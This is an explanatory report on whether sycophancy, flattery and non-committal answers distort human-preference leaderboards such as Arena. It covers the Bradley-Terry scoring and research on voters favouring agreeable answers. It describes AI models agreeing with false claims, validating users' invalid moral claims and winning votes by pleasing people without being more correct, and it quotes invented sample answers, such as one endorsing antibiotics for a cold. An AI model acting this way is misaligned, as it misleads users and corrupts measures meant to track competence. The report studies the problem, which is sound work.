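# Sycophancy and non-committal answers as a confound in human-preference leaderboards for language models

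## How does a preference leaderboard turn votes into a ranking?

A preference leaderboard ranks language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using people's votes on which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The largest, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before taking its present name in January 2026.

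Most tests of language models mark answers against a known solution. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out Arena's method, gives two main reasons for asking people instead. Fixed exam questions tend to leak into developers' training data, so scores on them lose meaning over time. And for many of the things people want from a chatbot, a definitive right answer is hard to establish or does not exist.

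The drawback is that a vote records what somebody liked. A model might win votes by agreeing with the user, flattering them, sounding confident, or avoiding any claim that could turn out wrong. It could then climb the leaderboard while doing worse on questions where correctness matters. Whether this happens, and how much, depends first on what people vote on and how the leaderboard uses the votes.

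### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor enters any prompt, Arena sends it to two models, and the two answers appear side by side without the models' names. Arena gives visitors no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues explain that a consistent scheme would be difficult to establish across so many different people, but anyone can say which of two answers is better.

The visitor then votes for one of the answers. In the design described by Chiang and colleagues, a visitor who cannot choose may press "tie" or "both are bad", or continue the conversation with the same two models until they can pick a winner. The models' names appear only after the vote. Arena then draws a new pair for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. Answers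 sometimes reveal which model wrote them, so Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker by name.

Arena does not pay its voters, and they don't have to vote when unsure. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. The team sorted the voters' prompts by topic and found about 600 clusters, including poetry, database queries, pet care and medical questions. The largest cluster held only 1% of the prompts.

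Conversations in that early data averaged 1.3 turns as of January 2024, so most ended after a single prompt and answer. This matters for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with, praising or yielding to the user when the facts or the situation call for correction or resistance. A model that starts out right can give way to a user's objection only in a second or later turn. Votes from that period therefore mainly reflect how models respond to a user's opening message, and much less how they behave when the user pushes back.

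### From votes to scores

To turn a pile of battles into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assigns each language model one number, its strength. For two models A and B with strengths s_A and s_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal strengths give 1/2. As A pulls ahead, the exponent becomes more negative and the probability approaches 1.

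The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. The odds that A beats B are e^(s_A − s_B), so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, or "log-odds". Because these differences add, the odds multiply. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, the formula predicts odds of 4 to 1 for A against C, an 80% win rate, even if A and C have never been compared directly. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without large numbers of votes on every pair.

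Nobody observes the strengths directly, so a computer searches for the set that would have made the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Real votes never fit perfectly (A may do worse against C than its record against B would suggest), so the result is a compromise across all the pairs. Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues showed some pairs more often than others to collect votes where they would reduce uncertainty most, then weighted each battle to correct for the imbalance.

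Until the end of 2023, Arena used the Elo system from chess, and people still often call its scores "Elo scores". Elo updates the ratings after every game, in proportion to how surprising the result was, so recent games count for more. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a given version of a language model mostly stays the same, and Arena has the full history of votes. Arena found that updating after every vote made the ratings unstable, so it switched to fitting all the votes at once.

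The published scores did keep the look of chess ratings. Arena's code, which *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reprints in part, uses a scale of 400, a base of 10 and a starting value of 1000. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* spells out the conversion. With Arena's values, and R for the published score, it is

R = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × s

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is about 174 points, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10 (about 2.303). The 1000 is arbitrary, since adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any prediction.

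Suppose model A wins 55% of its battles against model B. Its odds of winning are 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.22. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20, and multiplying that by 174 gives a lead of about 35 points. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and a 75% win rate to 191. If a tie counts as half a win, the same 55% could come from 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses in a hundred battles.

Actual leads can be modest. In late 2023, Arena scored two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 1201 and 1152 points and called the difference significant. By the formula, a 49-point lead means voters would prefer the higher-scoring version about 57% of the time.

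Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limited number of votes. Arena uses these ranges to calculate a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could plausibly hold. For example, the best possible rank for a hypothetical model with a score of 1450, give or take 5, is one place below all the models whose entire range lies above 1455. If a habit of style raised this model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 52%, its score would rise by 14 points, more than the 10-point width of its interval. More votes would not remove this gain, because the interval covers only chance variation in the votes and not tastes that voters share.

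The calculation uses only which models were compared and which won. A vote has the same effect on the scores whether the voter chose an answer because it was correct or because it was agreeable. However, Arena has an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, called style control, that adjusts for measurable features of the answers, such as length.

### What a high place is worth

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, observe that such rankings affect which models people choose, how much publicity and funding companies get, and ultimately developers' revenue. Developers also enter unfinished models in Arena under code names before release to see how much voters like them. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company also shares some user feedback with developers to help them build better models.

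In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the company had annualized revenue of more than $100 million, over 82 million votes to date and 10 million visitors a month. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the revenue comes from selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies, which pay according to use. Some of the firms whose models Arena ranks are therefore also its customers. In October investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). At the same time Arena released an Alignment Index, which is meant to measure how AI can deviate from human values in real use. Arena now also measures factual accuracy.

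### Behaviours that are easy to confuse

Complaints about vote-winning answers often group together several habits that have little in common. Suppose a user writes, "I've caught a cold, so I'm finishing last year's leftover antibiotics to kill the virus. Good plan?" A good answer would be that the plan will not work, because antibiotics act on bacteria, not on the viruses that cause colds. This is pushback, an answer that challenges the user's claim, plan or premise. Here are seven other answers, all invented.

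| Behaviour | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with a false claim | "Yes, finishing the course should clear the virus in a few days." |
| Flattery | "I'm impressed by how well you look after yourself! Antibiotics don't work on colds, though." |
| Unwarranted confidence | "Don't bother. Your cold will be gone by Thursday." |
| Vagueness | "Medicines affect people differently, and a lot depends on the situation." |
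| Presenting all sides | "Some people find antibiotics helpful for a cold and others advise against them. Both have their reasons." |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether antibiotics work on colds." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss medicines." |

Agreeing with the false claim is the plainest case of sycophancy. The measurable core of sycophancy is inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing or failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A researcher has to know whether the claim is true to recognise such agreement. If the user had written that antibiotics are useless against colds, "yes" would have been correct and should not count as sycophancy.

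The flattering answer gives correct medical advice. Its praise is out of place, but a user who read to the end would not take the pills. Flattery and false agreement often occur together, but an answer can flatter the user without agreeing to anything false, so evidence that voters like compliments does not show that they reward falsehoods.

The confident answer gives sound advice and shows no sign of agreeing with the user. Its problem is that it gives a date nobody could know.

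A non-committal answer may be vague, present all sides, change the subject or refuse, and it leaves the user without a position that anyone could check. Each of these can be appropriate. One prompt that Arena published from its early data asked how to balance freedom of speech against the distractions and distortions of misinformation, and an answer that sets out several views may be the best one available. But presenting two sides of the antibiotics question is misleading, because all the evidence supports one side.

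A model abstains when it openly admits that it does not know the answer. Abstaining is a poor answer here because the fact is well established, but it would be the best answer if the model could only guess. It also shows the user that they should look elsewhere, which a vague answer hides.

Never admitting uncertainty and never committing to an answer are nearly opposite failings, though they can sound like the same complaint about evasive chatbots. A model that never admits uncertainty always gives a definite answer, even when it is guessing, and a voter who cannot check that answer may well prefer it to an honest "I don't know". A model that never commits gives no definite answer, so a voter who wanted one has good reason to pick the other response. If the first habit gains votes and the second loses them, a study that grouped both under a heading such as "handles uncertainty badly" could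 find no effect on votes because the two cancelled out. Agreeing with a false claim counts as committing, as when the antibiotics answer that begins with "yes" takes a clear but wrong position.

A behaviour can affect the order of models on a leaderboard only if models differ in it, and they differ widely in at least one of these behaviours. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, a test whose questions rest on nonsensical premises. Across more than 80 models, the share of answers that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% to 91%. These figures come from a purpose-built test rather than from battles, so they don't show which models voters prefer.

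### Tasks with a right answer

A precision task is the opposite of a question of taste, because its answer can be marked right or wrong without asking whether anyone liked it. Examples include sums, requests for a date, and requests for code that must pass a set of tests. The antibiotics question contains a precision task, because it depends on a fact that anyone can look up.

Arena's prompts mix many precision tasks with requests for poems and film suggestions, and this mix affects the score. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a weaker model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python, which would be a lead of nearly 600 points on Arena's scale, but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations, a lead of about 23 points. When the problem-solving gap between two models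 narrows like this, the manner of their answers can decide more of the votes.

In the same paper, the team directly tested how well voters notice errors. They took 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models and had graduate students judge the answers again without knowing which model wrote each. The students looked up facts as they went and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with individual members of this expert group 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute the shortfall of five to ten percentage points mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The voters' agreement with the experts is respectable for unpaid strangers, but GPT-4 Turbo won more than three-quarters of the votes, and a better answer is easier to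 spot when the gap in quality is wide.

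## When does pleasing the voter count as a confound?

A confound is a property that affects votes and differs between models, but lies outside what the score should measure. Agreeableness could easily meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on what the score should estimate. Agreeableness, like wit, belongs in a score that estimates which answers people like as they read them, but it distorts a score that readers treat as a measure of competence, meaning how reliably a model gives correct and useful answers. Arena's statements support both interpretations of its score.

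### Liking as the target

In 2025 Arena wrote that its leaderboard is "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer". In slides for a 2024 conference, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction the ultimate metric. In keeping with that aim, Arena tells visitors to decide which answer best fits their needs and does not mention checking which is more accurate.

If a leaderboard is meant to measure what people prefer, a vote for the friendlier answer is good data. Similarly, sweetness is not a confound in a blind tasting meant to find out which lemonade people like. Many prompts, such as a request for a poem, have no correct answer, so preference is the only thing to measure. NVIDIA, which offers its own arena software, recommends in its documentation using human votes for subjective questions, such as which of two captions reads better, and an ordinary metric where a known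 right answer exists.

Another argument for leaving agreeableness in the score is that removing it disrespects voters, because the operator decides for them that one of their tastes should not count. And if preferences are the target, a developer who tunes a model to suit them is improving it. Arena takes this view, saying it is positive when testing helps models optimise for the preferences of millions of people.

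But people's preferences can change once they know more. The person with a cold may vote for an answer saying that leftover antibiotics should clear the virus, then regret it a week later. "Genuinely prefer" and "best fits your needs" could both refer to what this person would choose if they knew the facts. The false reassurance would lower a score based on informed preferences, much as it would lower a score of competence. Arena collects votes before most people can act on the answer, so a vote is closer to a measure of what they like in the moment.

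### Competence as the target

Elsewhere Arena describes its work in terms of performance. It says on its company page that it advances AI by "rigorously measuring model performance", and in its FAQ that more votes make the leaderboard reflect real-world performance better. *Our response*, Arena's 2025 reply to critics, gives the company's mission as truthful and scientific evaluation and argues that any non-trivial gain in score has to come from substantial improvements to the model. That is true almost by definition if "improvement" means being liked more, but if it means being right more often, the argument assumes that a model couldn't rise by becoming more agreeable, which is what worries critics.

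Arena's backers have encouraged the second reading. The company announced its first large funding round under the title *LMArena and The Future of AI Reliability*. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) explained why the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested. Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become a seal of approval like the one *Good Housekeeping* magazine gives household products, and looked ahead to models reliable enough for hospitals to trust their diagnoses. Measuring how much people enjoy reading a diagnosis would do little to show whether a hospital can trust it.

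Many readers take the ranking as a list of the best models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena as the go-to leaderboard for ranking the most capable AI systems, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that people widely cite it as a measure of quality. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, observed that investors were using these scores to judge billions of dollars of investment, although some traits that appeal to voters may have little to do with a model's quality. The programmer Sean Goedecke once thought Arena was the best possible way to find the strongest model, but in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?* he explains that he came to think judging a stray answer is too different from using a model for work, where someone debugging a program, for example, soon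 finds out whether the advice was good.

The harshest critic is Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in other ways of evaluating models. It accuses the field of treating the ranking as gospel, and reports that it disagreed with 52% of 500 votes it examined. In one battle the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. That vote is a mistake if the leaderboard measures competence, and a valid vote if it measures liking. (It is no evidence of sycophancy, because the winner may simply have sounded more confident.)

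*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers, five of whom had known little or nothing about model leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough first guide for narrowing the choice of models, and all preferred leaderboards based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Eight people are too few to represent everyone who uses a leaderboard. Still, a researcher who uses a ranking to draw up a shortlist wants to know which models are competent, even if the researcher trusts the ranking only a little.

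*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that preference-based evaluation favours perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrains correctness and honesty. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Both descriptions are compatible with Arena's statement that it shows what people prefer, but they conflict with the inference that a higher-ranked model is more likely to be right, which is the inference that sycophancy threatens.

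### Two traits behind one vote

A competent model is more likely to answer correctly, and voters who notice that an answer is correct are more likely to choose it. An agreeable model is more likely to side with the user, which may also win over voters who enjoy agreement. The score combines the two influences without showing how much each contributed.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang gave a similar example for writing style in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They imagined one model whose answers are correct but terse, and another whose answers are less correct but long and attractively formatted. They wanted a score closer to a model's "intrinsic ability", though they conceded that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

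How much agreeableness distorts a ranking of competence depends on how the two traits correlate across models. If more competent models also tend to be more agreeable, perhaps because the richest developers work hard on both, most models will still be in the right order, but the gaps between them will look too wide. If more competent models contradict their users more often, the gaps will shrink or reverse. Even with no correlation, individual models can rank too high or too low.

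The influences are also hard to separate when they are correlated. Li and colleagues pointed out that explaining the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better, so length may be partly a sign of quality. Agreeableness may be too, since a model that understands what the user meant may give an answer that is both more accurate and more welcome. A statistical correction that removed everything associated with agreeableness would also remove some of the effect of competence.

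### When agreement is the right answer

Pleasing the voter and being competent overlap most obviously when the voter's claim is true. A voter who rewards a model for agreeing with a true claim is rewarding accuracy, even if they also enjoy being right. Agreement can make the score a worse measure of competence only when the claim is false or unwarranted.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, built this distinction into their measurements. They first give each of the user's claims a validity label, such as valid, invalid, contested among experts, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. They then rate the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They need both the label and the rating to identify inappropriate agreement and its opposite, inappropriate pushback, in which a model strongly challenges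 a valid claim. If they measured only inappropriate agreement, a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score.

Counting how often a model agrees can therefore mislead. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a test that presents each side of a question to a model 20 times. On cats versus dogs, the model agreed with one side in 100% of trials and with the other in 95%. On evolution, it agreed with one side every time and never with the other. Testing only the side that got 100% agreement would make the model's behaviour look the same on both topics. Testing both sides shows that it was following the user on pets but not on evolution.

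Agreeing with the user about pets does little harm, because there is no fact to get wrong. But on a question about sugar, which the paper classes as a "soft fact", the model agreed with one side 90% of the time and with the other 74% of the time. At least one of two contradictory claims is false, so a model that usually agrees with both must often endorse a false one.

Some claims don't fit clearly into this scheme. It makes little sense to correct a religious belief as if it were a wrong date, and where experts disagree, flatly endorsing the user's side may overstate the case without being false. Non-committal answers need similar care, because voters would also distort a leaderboard read as a measure of competence if they penalized a model for honestly saying "I don't know" when it could only guess.

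### A worked example

Suppose that 100 prompts each contain a claim by the user, and that 80 of the claims are true and 20 are false. Model A affirms the true claims and corrects the false ones, while Model B affirms all of them. A is right on all 100 prompts and B on 80, and their answers are otherwise equally good.

On the 80 true claims, the two models give matching answers, so voters split evenly and each model wins 40 battles. On the 20 false claims, suppose voters choose B's agreeing answer over A's correct one 60% of the time, so B wins 12 battles and A wins 8. Overall, B wins 52 battles to A's 48, a lead of about 14 points on Arena's scale, although B is wrong on a fifth of the prompts and A on none.

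More generally, if f is the share of prompts with a false claim and q is the share of voters who choose the agreeing answer on those prompts,

B's win rate = 0.5 + f × (q − 0.5)

The sign of q − 0.5 decides who leads. With f fixed at 0.2, the outcomes are as follows.

| Voters choosing the agreeing answer on false claims | B's win rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | B leads by 70 points |
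| 60% | 52% | B leads by 14 points |
| 50% | 50% | Equal scores |
| 40% | 48% | A leads by 14 points |
| 0% | 40% | A leads by 70 points |

A overtakes B once voters choose the correction more than half the time. But the score can misrepresent the models' competence without ranking the wrong one first. If voters can't tell which answer is right and choose at random, the models tie, and the 20 prompts that B got wrong don't affect the result. If 60% of voters favour the correction, A leads, but by only a fifth of the margin it would have if all of them did. Failing to notice errors is enough to shrink A's lead, while B leads only if voters tend to prefer the agreeing answer.

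The size of B's advantage also depends on the prompts. If half the claims were false, the same 60% preference would give B 55% of the battles and a lead of 35 points. If only half of all prompts contained a claim, with the original mix of true and false, and voters split evenly on the rest, the lead would fall to 7 points. A small advantage for A elsewhere could also cancel B's lead. In the original example, A would draw level by winning 52.5% of the battles on the 80 true claims, perhaps by explaining things a little better. An effect of this size could change the order of close rivals but not put a weak model above a much stronger one.

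Whether agreeableness distorts the ranking, and in whose favour, is an empirical question, because voters could lean either way. The voter usually wrote the claim and may well believe it. If so, B's answer looks accurate, and even a voter trying hard to reward accuracy would choose it. But a battle shows A's correction beside B's agreement, and seeing both may be enough to change the voter's mind. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded real Arena votes, they found that in battles where only one answer wrongly agreed, that answer won about 55% of the time. That rate would put B ahead by about 7 points.

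## Do voters prefer answers that agree with them?

Much of the concern about agreeable chatbots goes back to work at Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined part of HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic had collected to train its models. Crowdworkers had read two answers to the same message and picked the more helpful one, much as Arena's voters do. If these workers favoured agreement, models trained on their choices could learn to agree with users.

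The team took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features. GPT-4 judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, which was friendlier, which was more assertive, and which better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. A feature scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if they were about equal. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts each choice from a weighted sum of the scores:

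P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)))

Here φ is the score for a feature and α is its weight. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted sum in place of the difference in strength. The regression was Bayesian, meaning the researchers first assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then used the workers' choices to revise that assumption. A positive weight means people tend to choose answers with that feature when the other 22 features are equal.

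The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of its fitting. A far larger preference model, an AI trained on the same data to predict which answer people will like, was correct about 72% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, even when the researchers removed a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though assertiveness sometimes predicted choices better. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win.

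None of these effects was large. The strongest features changed an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, which corresponds to a lead of about 42 points on Arena's scale.

The belief feature also included agreement that isn't sycophantic. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's beliefs or preferences, whether or not the user was right. An answer that confirmed a true belief, or gave a vegetarian a meatless recipe, would count as a match.

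Sharma and colleagues tested false beliefs separately. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that climate change is a hoax and that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, they paired an answer that agreed with it with one that corrected it and explained why. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Unlike Arena's voters, who judge replies to their own prompts, these workers were judging replies to other people's misconceptions.

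Corrections also scored better when they included an explanation, at least with the preference model that Anthropic used in training Claude 2. This model rated the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated an explained correction above the agreeing answer, although the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

### Agreement in Arena's votes

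The fullest test so far is an October 2026 study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta, who use validity labels to tell warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 battles from Arena's data and kept the 12,759 in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then rated each answer on the team's seven-step scale: strong challenge (0), soft challenge (1), clarifying questions (2), neutral (3), omission (4), implicit validation (5) and explicit validation (6).

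The later steps catch answers that agree only implicitly. In one of the team's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism and gets the answer that the science is complex and still debated. This doesn't state that vaccines cause autism, but it presents a settled question as open, so it counts as wrongly agreeing.

To check the grader, three of the researchers labeled 299 answers as wrongly agreeing or not, then discussed the ones they had labeled differently. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 answers, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader labeled the answer as wrongly agreeing and most of the researchers did not, so it probably overstates how common wrong agreement is. On another 99 examples, the grader matched the verdict of five experts 93% of the time.

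With this grader, the comparison between winning and losing answers came out as follows.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the first percentage minus the third, in percentage points. In just over half of the Arena battles, the two answers were equally agreeable, so agreeableness could not have decided the vote. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time (28.4 out of 48.2). With 12,759 battles, chance alone would move the Arena gap by only about 1.2 points either way.

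HH-RLHF has a bigger gap than Arena, but only because fewer of its pairs were equally agreeable. When the answers differed, the more agreeable one again won about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by annotators in five countries, it won about 52%. Community Alignment was built to capture people's differing values, and it presents four answers at a time, which the researchers split into pairs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have approached the task differently from Arena's voters, who pick the answer they like. We can't tell from this comparison which difference matters, because the people, prompts and instructions all vary.

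The 92% accuracy figure applies to judging whether an answer wrongly agreed. Deciding which of two answers is more agreeable is harder. When the team repeated the grading with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, these models matched the first grader's comparison in only 54% and 61% of pairs, respectively. Much of the disagreement was about whether a pair was tied. The gap in Arena was still similar with all three graders, between 8.6 and 10.2 points. If the graders' errors are random, they shrink the measured gap rather than create one, so the true gap may be somewhat larger.

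### When agreement wins most

The 8.6-point gap would not distort a ranking of competence if it came entirely from voters rewarding agreement with true claims, so the team split the battles by the validity and subject of the user's claim. The table gives the gap in percentage points for several of these groups.

| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
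| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +12.1 | +11.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +7.9 | +8.6 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference does appear where agreement is appropriate: voters in all three datasets leaned towards answers that confirmed a true fact.

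The preference in the last row is harder to excuse. When Arena users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points, the largest gap in the table. For example, a user might describe a quarrel with a friend and blame the friend for something that was plainly the user's own fault. The voter is often that same user and may simply want support. In Community Alignment the gap was slightly negative, which suggests that a preference for unwarranted support is not universal.

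The 23.4-point figure is less certain than the overall gap. The team reported only groups with more than 100 comparisons, and a group barely above that minimum would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Each battle also takes the label of its least valid claim, and Arena battles averaged about 2.5 claims, so some users in the "invalid" group also said things that deserved agreement. The scale does not distinguish a patient correction from a scolding one, so some voters may have objected to the tone rather than the disagreement.

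The user's attitude also matters. The grader rated openness as low when a user seemed defensive or sought approval, and high when they invited criticism. On valid claims in Arena, the gap was 21.8 points for low-openness users and 13.4 for high-openness users. On invalid claims from high-openness users, it was −3.5, so the less agreeable answer won slightly more often. Voters who invite criticism seem at least somewhat willing to reward a correction. But Arena had the largest share of low-openness users among the datasets for which the team charted openness, and this makes its votes more favourable to agreement.

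Arena voters favoured agreeable answers more when the user's claim was more consequential, with the gap growing from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. In HH-RLHF the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were choosing as if they had written the requests, so they had less to lose from an unwelcome answer than someone asking about their own health or money. That might explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

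### Wrong agreement and wrong contradiction

The agreeableness scale mixes harmless agreement with sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also ran a comparison that counted only wrongful agreement. In 10.9% of Arena battles only the preferred answer wrongly agreed, and in 8.8% only the rejected answer did. The gap is 2.0 points when calculated from the unrounded figures. HH-RLHF had a similar gap of 2.3 points, while Community Alignment had almost none.

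Voters reacted more strongly to inappropriate pushback, the opposite error, although it was less common. In 6.3% of Arena battles only the losing answer made this mistake, against 2.2% in which only the winner did. An answer that wrongly contradicted the user therefore lost about 74% of these battles, whereas one that wrongly agreed won about 55%. People who know they are right can recognise a bad correction, and voting against it is a sensible judgment about competence. Part of the apparent reward for agreeableness in Arena is therefore a penalty for contradicting users who were correct.

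These findings do not prove that voters choose answers because the answers agree with them. The two answers in an Arena vote usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may also be longer, clearer or warmer. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for 22 other features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated valid claims from invalid ones, but neither study did both. A study that did both on the same Arena votes would give a better estimate of the effect of agreement.

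### Advice and personal conflicts

Many requests for advice contain no claim that can be judged true or false, but an answer can still flatter the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, meaning protecting the user's self-image by affirming them or not challenging them. They compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 advice questions from three preference datasets. Emotional validation, such as telling users they are right to feel as they do, appeared in 38% of preferred answers and 33% of rejected ones.

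Preferred answers were also slightly more likely to be indirect (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem without question (18% against 19%, a difference that could be due to chance). In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, validation was rare, appearing in 5% of preferred answers and 4% of rejected ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data rewards social sycophancy. Their figures support a modest reward for comforting language, but not for leaving a user's assumptions unchallenged.

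Experiments can isolate the effect of agreement better than existing votes can, because the researchers decide who receives an agreeable answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant was randomly assigned a reply that sided with either the writer or the forum.

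In the third experiment, 800 participants described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

Across the three experiments, agreement made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The live conversations produced the smallest changes. Yet participants thought better of the model that had agreed with them. After the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted its competence 8% more and its morality 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher (preprint of this research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

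Participants also described the agreeing and disagreeing models as "objective" or "fair" about equally often. People who cannot tell that a model favors their views will have trouble discounting that bias when they vote.

These experiments show that agreement itself can raise ratings, but they do not measure how people would vote in Arena. Each participant saw only one adviser, so none could compare a supportive reply with a critical one. In the live conversations, the model that did not agree was instructed to condemn the participant, even though the researchers had sought ambiguous conflicts. The agreeing model may have received higher ratings partly because the other model was unfair to participants.

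*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment that came closer to a leaderboard battle. Five hundred people held short conversations about personal topics with three unlabelled AI systems. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance.

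People who chose the supportive system tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging system more often said it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people rated supportive and neutral systems about equally on practical advice and new perspectives, but rated the supportive one higher on understanding and validation. Many people apparently enjoy support without believing it comes with better information.

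However, approval does not keep rising as a model agrees more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One version put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic, one was strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no instructions about its manner. Each of nearly 400 participants used one version, either to discuss policy questions such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written.

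Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline. With about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest gain. The baseline was also fairly agreeable. On one test it sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. A developer whose model is already this agreeable may gain little by making it more so, but may lose approval by making it blunter.

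### What agreement could be worth on the leaderboard

The Arena figures give a rough estimate of how much agreeableness could move a score. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, but one gives the more agreeable answer whenever the two differ. If voters split evenly when the answers are equally agreeable, the agreeable model's win rate is 50% plus half the 8.6-point gap, or 54.3%. That is a lead of about 30 points on Arena's scale.

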